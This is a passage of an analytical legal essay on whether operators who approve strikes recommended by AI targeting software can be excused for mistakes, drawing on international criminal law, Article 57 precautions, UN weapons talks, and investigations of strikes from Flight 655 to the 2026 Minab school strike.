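Variant C is harder because the operator is wrong about the building but right about the children. Believing the label may mean that the operator did not intend to attack civilians, but it does not rebut the charge that they expected the strike to kill children and judged those deaths clearly excessive.

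### When the software says that a strike is lawful

The operator in variant F has also made a mistake of fact, because the building holds no weapons, and that mistake may decide the case. To see what the system's legal conclusion adds, suppose instead that the building holds a few crates of rifles and that the operator knows that about forty displaced people are sheltering there.

The system's report that an attack is within the legal limit could be wrong because the system predicted four deaths when forty were likely. An operator who relied on the low figure would have made a mistake of fact. Or the system could have correctly predicted forty deaths but compared them with a limit that was far too high. An operator who knew that forty deaths were predicted and accepted the result would have made a mistake of law. If the screen shows only "within legal limit", the operator cannot tell which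 error the system has made, and a court would have to find out what the operator had assumed.

Coco, in *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law*, distinguishes two mistakes about the law: not knowing that a rule forbids the act, and misunderstanding a legal term in the definition of the crime. Under Article 32, reproduced by Public.Law, a mistake of law can exclude responsibility only if it negates the mental element or falls under Article 33.

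Few mistakes of law negate the mental element, because most war crimes do not require the accused to know the law. One exception is wilfully depriving a prisoner of war of a fair trial. Coco writes that the accused must know what rights the prisoner has. Usually, though, knowing the facts is enough. For the war crime of killing protected persons, the Elements of Crimes, excerpted in *Article 8 War crimes*, require the killer to have been aware of the facts that gave the victims their protected status. The killer need not have known the legal status itself.

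Suppose a system correctly identifies a man as a grocer who sells food to fighters, and classifies him as a lawful target for that reason. The operator knows the facts that make the grocer a civilian and is wrong only about their legal consequence, so Article 32 would not excuse an attack on him. If the system had wrongly identified the same man as firing rockets, the operator would have made a mistake of fact and would lack the mental element.

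Judge Antoine Kesia-Mbe Mindua, dissenting in part in Al Hassan, thought that the defendant, who believed floggings were lawful under Sharia, could not be expected to know that they were criminal. Coco objects that Mindua did not identify any element of the crimes that required knowledge of the law. A sincere belief that the punishments were lawful might have reduced the sentence, but under Article 32 it could not lead to an acquittal. An operator whose only defence was that the software had approved the strike would face the same objection.

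Disproportionate attacks are different because, under footnote 37, the crime requires the operator to have judged the harm clearly excessive. Suppose two operators know about the rifles and the forty people and see the same report from the system. The first accepts the report without considering whether the harm is excessive, and could be acquitted because they never made that judgement. The second thinks that forty deaths are clearly excessive for a few crates of rifles, but assumes that the law must allow whatever the software approves. This operator is mistaken only about whether the law forbids the strike, which is no excuse under Article 32.

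An operator who never considered whether the expected deaths were too many therefore has a better defence than one who did. Judges could reduce this problem by inferring from the facts that the operator must have considered it. If the screen had shown four hundred expected deaths, they might not believe that the operator had never asked whether this was too many. If it had shown forty deaths and a larger store of weapons, they would find this harder to infer.

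The comparison with superior orders is closest for the operator who thought the harm was excessive but trusted the software on the law. Like a soldier who trusts an order, this operator knows the facts but relies on a source they consider better informed about the law. The operator might have had a defence under Article 33 if a commander had ordered the strike and its illegality was not manifest, but would have none if the system had only recommended it, despite holding the same false belief for much the same reason.

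There are reasons to treat these operators alike. The army gave both the software and two minutes to decide, and neither is a lawyer. The judges in the High Command case let field commanders assume that higher legal authorities had settled a technical question about prisoners' labour. An operator might just as reasonably assume that military lawyers had approved the software's legal limit.

But this assumption may be false. The law gives no figure for excessive harm, so someone must have chosen the figure the software uses. If the army's lawyers set the limit for this kind of operation, the output reflects their advice, although no calculation can settle every case. If a programmer entered it as a placeholder, the operator is relying on a legal judgement that nobody made. The same green tick could appear in both cases.

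A commander's order also comes from a person who can be asked to explain it and may be punished for giving it. The German Admiralty had given Karl Neumann, whom the Leipzig court acquitted over the sinking of the Dover Castle, both an order and a claim that the attack was lawful. The operator in variant F has received only the claim, which is not enough for a defence under Article 33, even if the operator had better reasons to believe it than Neumann did.

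## What the operator must check before an attack

An operator who makes an honest but careless mistake may avoid conviction at the International Criminal Court, but the law on the conduct of attacks still requires the operator to take care before the strike. Its main source is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### The duty to verify a target

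Article 57 requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An operator who can accept or reject a recommendation decides on an attack in the ordinary sense. Switzerland once had a reservation limiting these duties to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, but it withdrew the reservation in 2005. Britain holds that the related duty to call off an attack binds only people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. The operator in variant C, who sees children on the live feed and can still reject the strike, has both.

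Britain and several other states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An army with a drone over the building may therefore have to look again when an army without one would not. In variant B, the operator only had to glance at a second screen to learn that the imagery was three years old, so the check was feasible. In variant A, the operator had no useful check left to make in the two minutes.

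Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. On proportionality, the trial judges in *Galić* similarly asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive casualties. The result of the strike does not determine whether the operator broke the rule. An operator who skips an easy check breaks it even if the building turns out to be full of rockets. The deaths of the displaced families in variant A do not prove that the operator broke it.

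A breach of this duty is not automatically a crime, because neither the Rome Statute nor the list of grave breaches in Additional Protocol I makes failure to verify a target a separate offence. The operator in variant B has probably breached Article 57, in which case the operator's state would be responsible for the violation and the army could discipline the operator. The failure can also be evidence at a trial. If logs show that an operator closed the second screen before every approval, judges may infer that the operator did not care what the targets were, which matters in a court that accepts recklessness.

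### How much doubt is too much

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. In the invented case, this presumption would protect the building if it looked like a block of flats, but would be harder to invoke if it looked like a military depot.

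The protocol does not say how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. Armies could hardly fight if the slightest uncertainty ruled out an attack, so Britain applies the presumption about people only where "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information. Britain adds that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The United States never joined the protocol, and its Law of War Manual long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. A 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

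How far an operator can trust a flag depends on how common real targets are in the population the system searches. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, more than half of the flags were wrong because so few of the buildings were weapons stores. An operator therefore cannot judge from a score of 0.91 alone how likely a flag is to be wrong.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a system examines 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters and 950 are civilians. It flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 10% of the civilians. That gives 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about 32% of the flags are right. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same system would flag 450 of them and 50 civilians, and 90% of its flags would be right.

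In general, if *p* is the share of fighters in the pool, the share of correct flags is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). Half the flags are correct when 10% of the pool are fighters. The results differ between these cases because the population changes while the software's error rates stay the same.

In the first pool, each person flagged is more likely than not to be a civilian. No reasonable commander who knew this would accept the flag as verification. In the second pool, one flag in ten is still wrong, and the law sets no maximum error rate.

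The population can also change while the system is in use. If 400 of the 500 fighters leave town, the system will flag 90 of the remaining 100 and the same 50 civilians. The share of correct flags will then fall from 90% to 64%, but an operator who relied on last month's figure would not notice.

Before relying on a score, an operator should know how often targets with that score have proved to be real, and whether the army tested this recently in a similar place. The operator should also know what data went into the score, how old they are, and how the testers decided which targets were real. If the testers compared the system's flags with an existing list of suspects, the system could do well on the test by repeating the list's mistakes.

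Nobody can work all this out in two minutes, so the army has to do it beforehand and display the answer next to the score. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions, armies are adopting such systems faster than anyone can test them, and data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

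The same arithmetic supports the military case for these systems. Analysts would find about seven fighters if they investigated 140 people chosen at random from the first pool, but 45 if they investigated the 140 whom the system flagged. Even a system whose flags are mostly wrong can make a search more than six times as productive, which is useful to an army with more data than its analysts can read.

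But the search still leaves 140 people to investigate. Investigating them takes 70 hours at half an hour each, or 47 minutes at 20 seconds each, the time one source described for Lavender. An army can use the hours the software saves for more careful checks or for more strikes, and whether civilians benefit depends largely on which it chooses.

### Opaque systems and borrowed evidence

A second source can remove much of the doubt. Suppose analysts check the 140 flagged people against another source with the same error rates as the system but unrelated errors. It will confirm as fighters about 40 of the 45 fighters and nine or ten of the 95 civilians. About 81% of the people both sources identify will be fighters, compared with 32% of everyone the system flagged.

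This works only if the sources are independent. If the system flagged a man because of his phone contacts, and an intelligence report that he is suspicious is based on the same contacts, the operator has only one piece of evidence, and the two will agree even when both are wrong. In the invented case, a colleague who confirmed the label by opening the same three-year-old picture would have added no evidence. The operator needs to know whether apparent confirmations come from separate sources.

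Operators often cannot find out how reliable an AI system's output is. Human Rights Watch gives several reasons besides the difficulty of tracing how a model reached its output. Users may not know what data went in, or how a chain of sensors, classifiers and interfaces affected the result. Secrecy rules and company contracts may hide this information, and a lack of documentation, training or time may keep users from learning what they could have known. The organisation concludes that people who cannot tell how unreliable an inference is cannot carry out their duties under the law of war.

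That conclusion goes too far when the operator has other evidence. Armies have long used sources they could not fully examine, such as informers with unknown motives. Article 57 requires verification of the target, and an operator who watches men carry rockets into a building has verified a good deal without understanding the software that identified it. The argument is much more convincing when the operator has only the system's output. The operator must then rely on the system's track record, and may not know what that record is or whether it applies to the area of the attack.

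### When the army sets the clock

What an operator can feasibly check depends partly on time. During the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence, in which a threat may arrive within seconds and a person cannot intervene meaningfully (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Nobody could reasonably expect a crew in that position to look for a second source.

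If an army allows an operator two minutes to check a building because it wants to strike more targets per day, the time limit is the army's policy, unlike the limit imposed by an incoming missile. British forces tested a targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia in 2025, and its promoters said it could shorten the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a party to a conflict should not be able to create time pressure and then cite it as the reason for omitting precautions. This seems right, since otherwise any army could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

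However, the argument applies to the party, and the operator did not choose the two-minute limit. If planners could have allowed an hour without military loss, they may have breached Article 57 even though the operator did everything possible in the time available. This is probably the best description of variant A.

The operator could still have rejected the recommendation, which needed no extra time. Where substantial doubt remains about a normally civilian building, the presumption is against attacking it. A reasonable commander might have approved the strike if the army had told the operator that labels with this score were nearly always right in that city. Approving the strike would be much harder to defend if the operator had been told nothing about the score's record.

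### What military rules ask of the person

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, compares the published policies of several allied forces.

| Policy | What it asks of people |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023 | Weapon designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
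| UK Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight"; a broader British defence policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context |
| NATO principles, 2021, revised in 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australian defence AI policy, March 2026 | AI use must be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls |

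According to The Cove, the same law underlies all of them, including the reasonable-commander test, and they differ mainly in the procedures, training and records they imply. None of the wording in the table specifies what an operator should check when a recommendation arrives. The American directive applies to weapon systems, and software that proposes a target but leaves the launch to someone else does not obviously count as one.

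The directive may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua story that relays Washington Post reporting. The government had not published a new version by late September.

The Cove illustrates the gap with a scene in which an allied country's system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander doesn't know whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, but the commander keeps thinking about it for six months.

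The article proposes procedures units could try now. An operator would read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and a warning about the data's origin, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising anything. A second person would have to approve riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask five set questions, including whether the evidence shows a lawful target "independent of the AI" and what the commander would ask if there were ten more seconds.

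These proposals are more useful than the word "appropriate" because someone can check afterwards whether an operator followed them. Asking about independent evidence would have exposed the problem in variant A, where the operator had only a label and a score. A warning about old data would have helped in variant B. Reading out a score is less valuable if nobody present knows what it means, and people under pressure could go through the whole exchange without thinking about it.

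The Cove also suggests that armies repeat their legal review when a supplier updates or replaces the model. An operator who has spent several months learning when to distrust a system may also have to relearn this after an update.

### Control or judgement

The policies reflect more than a decade of dispute among diplomats under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Many states want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", while the United States and some of its allies prefer "appropriate human judgment". The talks concern autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, so they don't directly cover an operator who approves each strike. But the dispute is about what a person must contribute to an attack, and armies use much the same terms when discussing software that only makes recommendations.

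Supporters of human control want a person to be able to affect what happens. In the United Nations transcript, Panama's delegate said that control was needed to determine who is legally responsible for a violation. Bangladesh did not want human involvement to become merely remote or procedural.

Britain's delegate pointed out that Article 57 requires judgements about expected harm and military advantage, and called control the means of carrying them out. In Britain's view, human control is only one such means, because the way an army designs and governs its systems also restrains them. Israel objected to "human judgment and control" as a single concept because it might suggest that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. People could instead exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission or activate it.

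The ICRC took a position between the two. Its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

Each term leaves out something the operator needs. An operator with complete control over a missile might still misjudge the building, and one who rightly suspects the label might have no way to delay the strike and look again. A court applying Israel's approach to variant E might find enough human judgement in the commander's choice of a 0.9 threshold. Bangladesh's objection also applies to variant E, because the operator is present for every strike but has no decision left to make. Article 57 is more demanding than either term in one respect, because its test is whether someone verified the particular target.

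### What states decided in 2026

In December 2025 the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment". Britain and Israel supported the new order, while Greece and Canada preferred the old one but could accept the change. Türkiye said for the record that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to a UN transcript.

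The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after what IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes as nearly 15 hours of revisions on the last day. The article relays Washington Post reporting based on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed a requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. They also reportedly removed the part of the draft closest to an operator's work, a provision that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

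The two governments did not respond to the newspaper. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This complaint gives the newspaper's account some support. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental. He said the report still required control and human judgement, and that people must be able to understand the anticipated effects of a weapon's use.

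The deletions did not weaken Article 57, which binds the states that joined the protocol regardless of any later report. The ICRC (2026) had told the group in August that the predictability and reliability requirements helped implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. If so, the deletions leave the ban in place but give armies and courts less guidance on how it applies to software.

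In November the treaty's members had to decide what to do with the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the conference works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

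Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

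### The call for a moratorium

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered recommendation software. But Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that the data are reliable, that the systems are predictable and explainable, and that users can mentally handle their speed and scale.

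An army that accepted the moratorium could lose a useful search tool while its enemy kept one, and it might also lose help in avoiding civilians. The Cove mentions Australian research on teaching weapons to recognise protected objects and signs of surrender, and Russia told the other members of the weapons convention that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Such benefits are possible, but that is not evidence that systems now in use have reduced harm, and Shabibi found no such evidence for Maven.

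The moratorium's effect depends on what "the basis for" means. Read strictly, it would stop any strike that began with a flag from the software, even if analysts had spent days confirming the target by other means. Read more narrowly, it would stop only strikes that rely on the software's output, and the Israeli army says its procedures already forbid those. Under either reading, the operator in variant A would have had to reject the recommendation, because only the label and the score supported the strike.

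## How mistaken strikes have been investigated and punished

There is no public record of a court trying an operator who blamed an AI recommendation for an unlawful strike. But armed forces have investigated attacks in which people trusted a wrong radar classification or an outdated intelligence file, or misread a system's correct output. These cases are the closest guide to what would happen to such an operator.

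### Flight 655 and the Tornado

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

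The crew could have checked the altitude, but their screens did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, so an operator had to compare successive readings. They looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. Someone warned that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers, whose ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

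Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the military's investigation, concluded that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. He recommended no action against anyone. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, proposed a letter of censure for the ship's anti-air warfare officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected the proposal. Nobody faced charges, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

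Rogers could not have blamed the system, because the information it gave was correct. People can sincerely remember a screen showing something it never showed, so a court needs the system's recordings to check an operator's claim about what it displayed.

In the Patriot case of March 2003, the error began when the battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The system also queried the Tornado's identification transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed.

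The crew had about a minute to decide and few ways to check the system's classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see much of what other units could. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited, but their training had taught them to fire quickly and trust the system. Neither country prosecuted them. They could not have been charged with attacking civilians, since the two dead were allied airmen. Eleven days after they fired, another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

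### Kunduz and Kabul

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The crew had the correct coordinates for the intended target, a different building that the Taliban had seized. But the aircraft had moved further out to avoid a suspected missile, and from there its targeting system pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a spoken description of the target and settled on the hospital.

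They had several chances to discover the mistake. MSF had given the American military the hospital's coordinates, and the military had put the hospital on its no-strike list. The gunship had taken off early without the list, and the data link that might have supplied it failed. When the aircraft moved closer again, the targeting system pointed to the right building, but the crew kept relying on the description. About a minute before firing, they sent headquarters the target's coordinates, and nobody there recognised them as the hospital's. The attack lasted about half an hour, during which MSF staff phoned American officers to tell them what was happening.

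The military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary penalties such as removal from command and reprimands, but none faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings in April 2016, said that the term "war crime" is normally reserved for intentional acts and that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. MSF answered that the seriousness of the breach did not depend on intent, and asked for an independent inquiry.

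The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. An American team followed one such car by drone for about eight hours and mistook water containers in it for explosives. The missile killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group.

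The team had far more time than the Patriot crew, but nobody on it was assigned to argue that the car was harmless. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, thought a viewer could easily have missed the child in real time. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

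### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International gives 156, including more than 120 children. In March, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of a reported 168 (OHCHR, 2026), and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. The mission's figure is probably the best available because it came later than Türk's and rests on a formal inquiry, but another UN communication in July still cited at least 168.

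American databases listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The listing had once been correct. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall separating the school from the IRGC's naval base was built between 2013 and 2016. The school and the base were still less than 100 yards apart.

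Much of what is known about the targeting comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the analyst's notes.

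Public sources could have shown that the site was a school, because it had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that the old data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. When such data are out of date, intelligence officers are supposed to consult another agency's satellite imagery before a strike. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might also have caught the error, but none reviewed the site. Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team of these specialists from ten people to one.

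It is not publicly known how long any one person spent reviewing the school. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that the effort to hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time for confirmation. Lack of time is a weak excuse for striking the school, because it was a fixed building and Washington helped choose when the war began. The wall had stood for about ten years, and planners could have checked the site long before the first strike.

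### What part the AI played

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials have confirmed that Maven helped select targets in the campaign. They have not confirmed what it did with this site. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If so, the school was already falsely labelled as a base when Maven received it, and the software did not introduce that error.

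The same sources said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. It is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly caught some already. The addition suggests that software could have made the check that staff wrongly assumed Maven was making, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

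Other accounts blame people. Albergotti (2026) does so in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relying on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. According to New York Times reporting cited by Völkerrechtsblog, an internal inquiry also called the strike a human error of a kind common in war. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, thinks old intelligence was a likelier cause than AI itself. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials similarly say that in the campaign as a whole, the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people may have been unable to keep up.

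These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because someone who approves a target in the belief that the software has checked its records has made a human error about the software. It remains only an allegation that this happened at Minab, since the sources are anonymous and the review is secret. Reports that Anthropic's Claude analysed intelligence within Maven do not show that it handled this site. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but that was his own assessment.

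If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff at Minab resemble the operator in variant B, who never looks at the date of the imagery. But the warning about the school was in a system that the planners did not use, so they would be more at fault for failing to look for newer images than for ignoring a warning available to them.

### The investigations into Minab

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. By mid-March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike.

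A general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held it, according to Egypt Independent. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers reportedly told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date. No charges or disciplinary measures have become public.

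In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding that American forces acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". On this view, they knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway.

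Press accounts differ on which crime the mission meant. Torpey and Anzalone report an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The second seems to fit the known facts better. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out that this was a precision strike on the school itself, not stray damage from the attack on the base.

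Either finding falls far short of a conviction. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases. Reasonable grounds are also much less than the proof a criminal court requires, and the quoted passages refer to the United States, not to any named person. Prosecutors would have to find one individual who both took part in the attack and was aware of the risk, but the analyst who noticed the changes did not plan the strike, and the planners did not see the analyst's remarks.

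Even then, recklessness would not be enough under the Rome Statute's ordinary rule. The International Criminal Court would probably never reach that question, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined the statute. The court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction over the strike or the UN Security Council referred the situation to it.

Lawyers are divided over the Minab attack much as they are over mistakes in general. In *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, Perez thinks that American forces broke the duty to take precautions, but that convictions are unlikely because intent is missing and negligence is not enough. He adds that if algorithmic errors become frequent, continuing to use a system with known flaws could one day imply an indirect intent to hit civilians. An article in Lawfare argues that sufficiently reckless conduct could already be a war crime, and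 that investigators should consider whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection helped cause the attack.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex" (2026)* objects that critics are alleging war crimes without key facts. It relies partly on Central Command's statement that the building stood on an active cruise missile base. Images of the dividing wall count against that description, although a nearby base could help explain how the old label survived. The objection is stronger on the mental element, because a satellite image can show what planners should have known but not what they knew. The unpublished interviews are the best evidence of what they knew.

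### Maven's earlier strikes

An earlier attack than Minab had raised such questions about Maven. In October 2019, as American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi reports that the vehicle was carrying farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it, so the commander had to judge that during the raid. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

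In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a study of the Maven software's early use in Somalia. Maven's developers had trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country before it arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that housed American special forces. *Maven's dawn* compares American strikes before and after the software's arrival and finds that civilian harm rose afterward.

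It is hard to show cause with a before-and-after comparison, because other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes grew. To use invented figures, if 10 strikes killed 5 civilians in the year before a system arrived and 40 strikes killed 12 in the year after, civilian deaths would have more than doubled while deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.3. The lower rate would not show that the system helped, because the later strikes might have hit less populated areas.

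A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes from the same months that did not. The number of strikes the software aided is still secret, so outsiders cannot make this comparison. The study is therefore weak evidence that Maven caused the additional harm. It is more useful against the claim that AI has made American targeting safer, because the public data from Somalia do not support that claim.

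### Why no court has ruled on reliance

None of these cases reached a criminal trial, so none produced a ruling on whether relying on a machine is a defence. Where investigators gave a reason, it was usually that the people involved had made an honest mistake. Votel said this almost explicitly about Kunduz. Because the crew believed they were attacking a Taliban position, they lacked intent and did not have to justify that belief.

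The source of the belief seems to have made little difference. Nobody faced charges in any of the three cases, although the Aegis system was right, the Patriot system was wrong, and no AI recommendation is known to have played a part at Kabul. This outcome is expected under the law of mistake, which turns on what the accused believed, regardless of who or what persuaded them.

But lack of intent does not fully explain the lack of trials. American military law also punishes negligent homicide and negligent dereliction of duty, and the Kunduz investigators found breaches serious enough to remove people from command. The military could have tried to prosecute some of them for negligence but chose administrative penalties instead. In all these cases, armed forces were deciding whether to prosecute their own members for attacks made during missions, so the lack of trials may be due as much to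 their reluctance to prosecute as to the law. An operator who followed an AI system's recommendation today could reasonably expect not to be prosecuted, but could not cite any judgment in which a court accepted the recommendation as an excuse.

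## Why people defer to machines and whether that lessens blame

An operator on trial for approving a false recommendation could argue that almost anyone would have trusted the machine. Psychologists have studied how often people do. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. They also study the opposite, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

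### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

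Participants saw an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and compared its wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an opinion that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The opinion was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

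The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues count 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians' as rejections of correct advice. These figures probably exaggerate distrust, because they seem to cover nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count.

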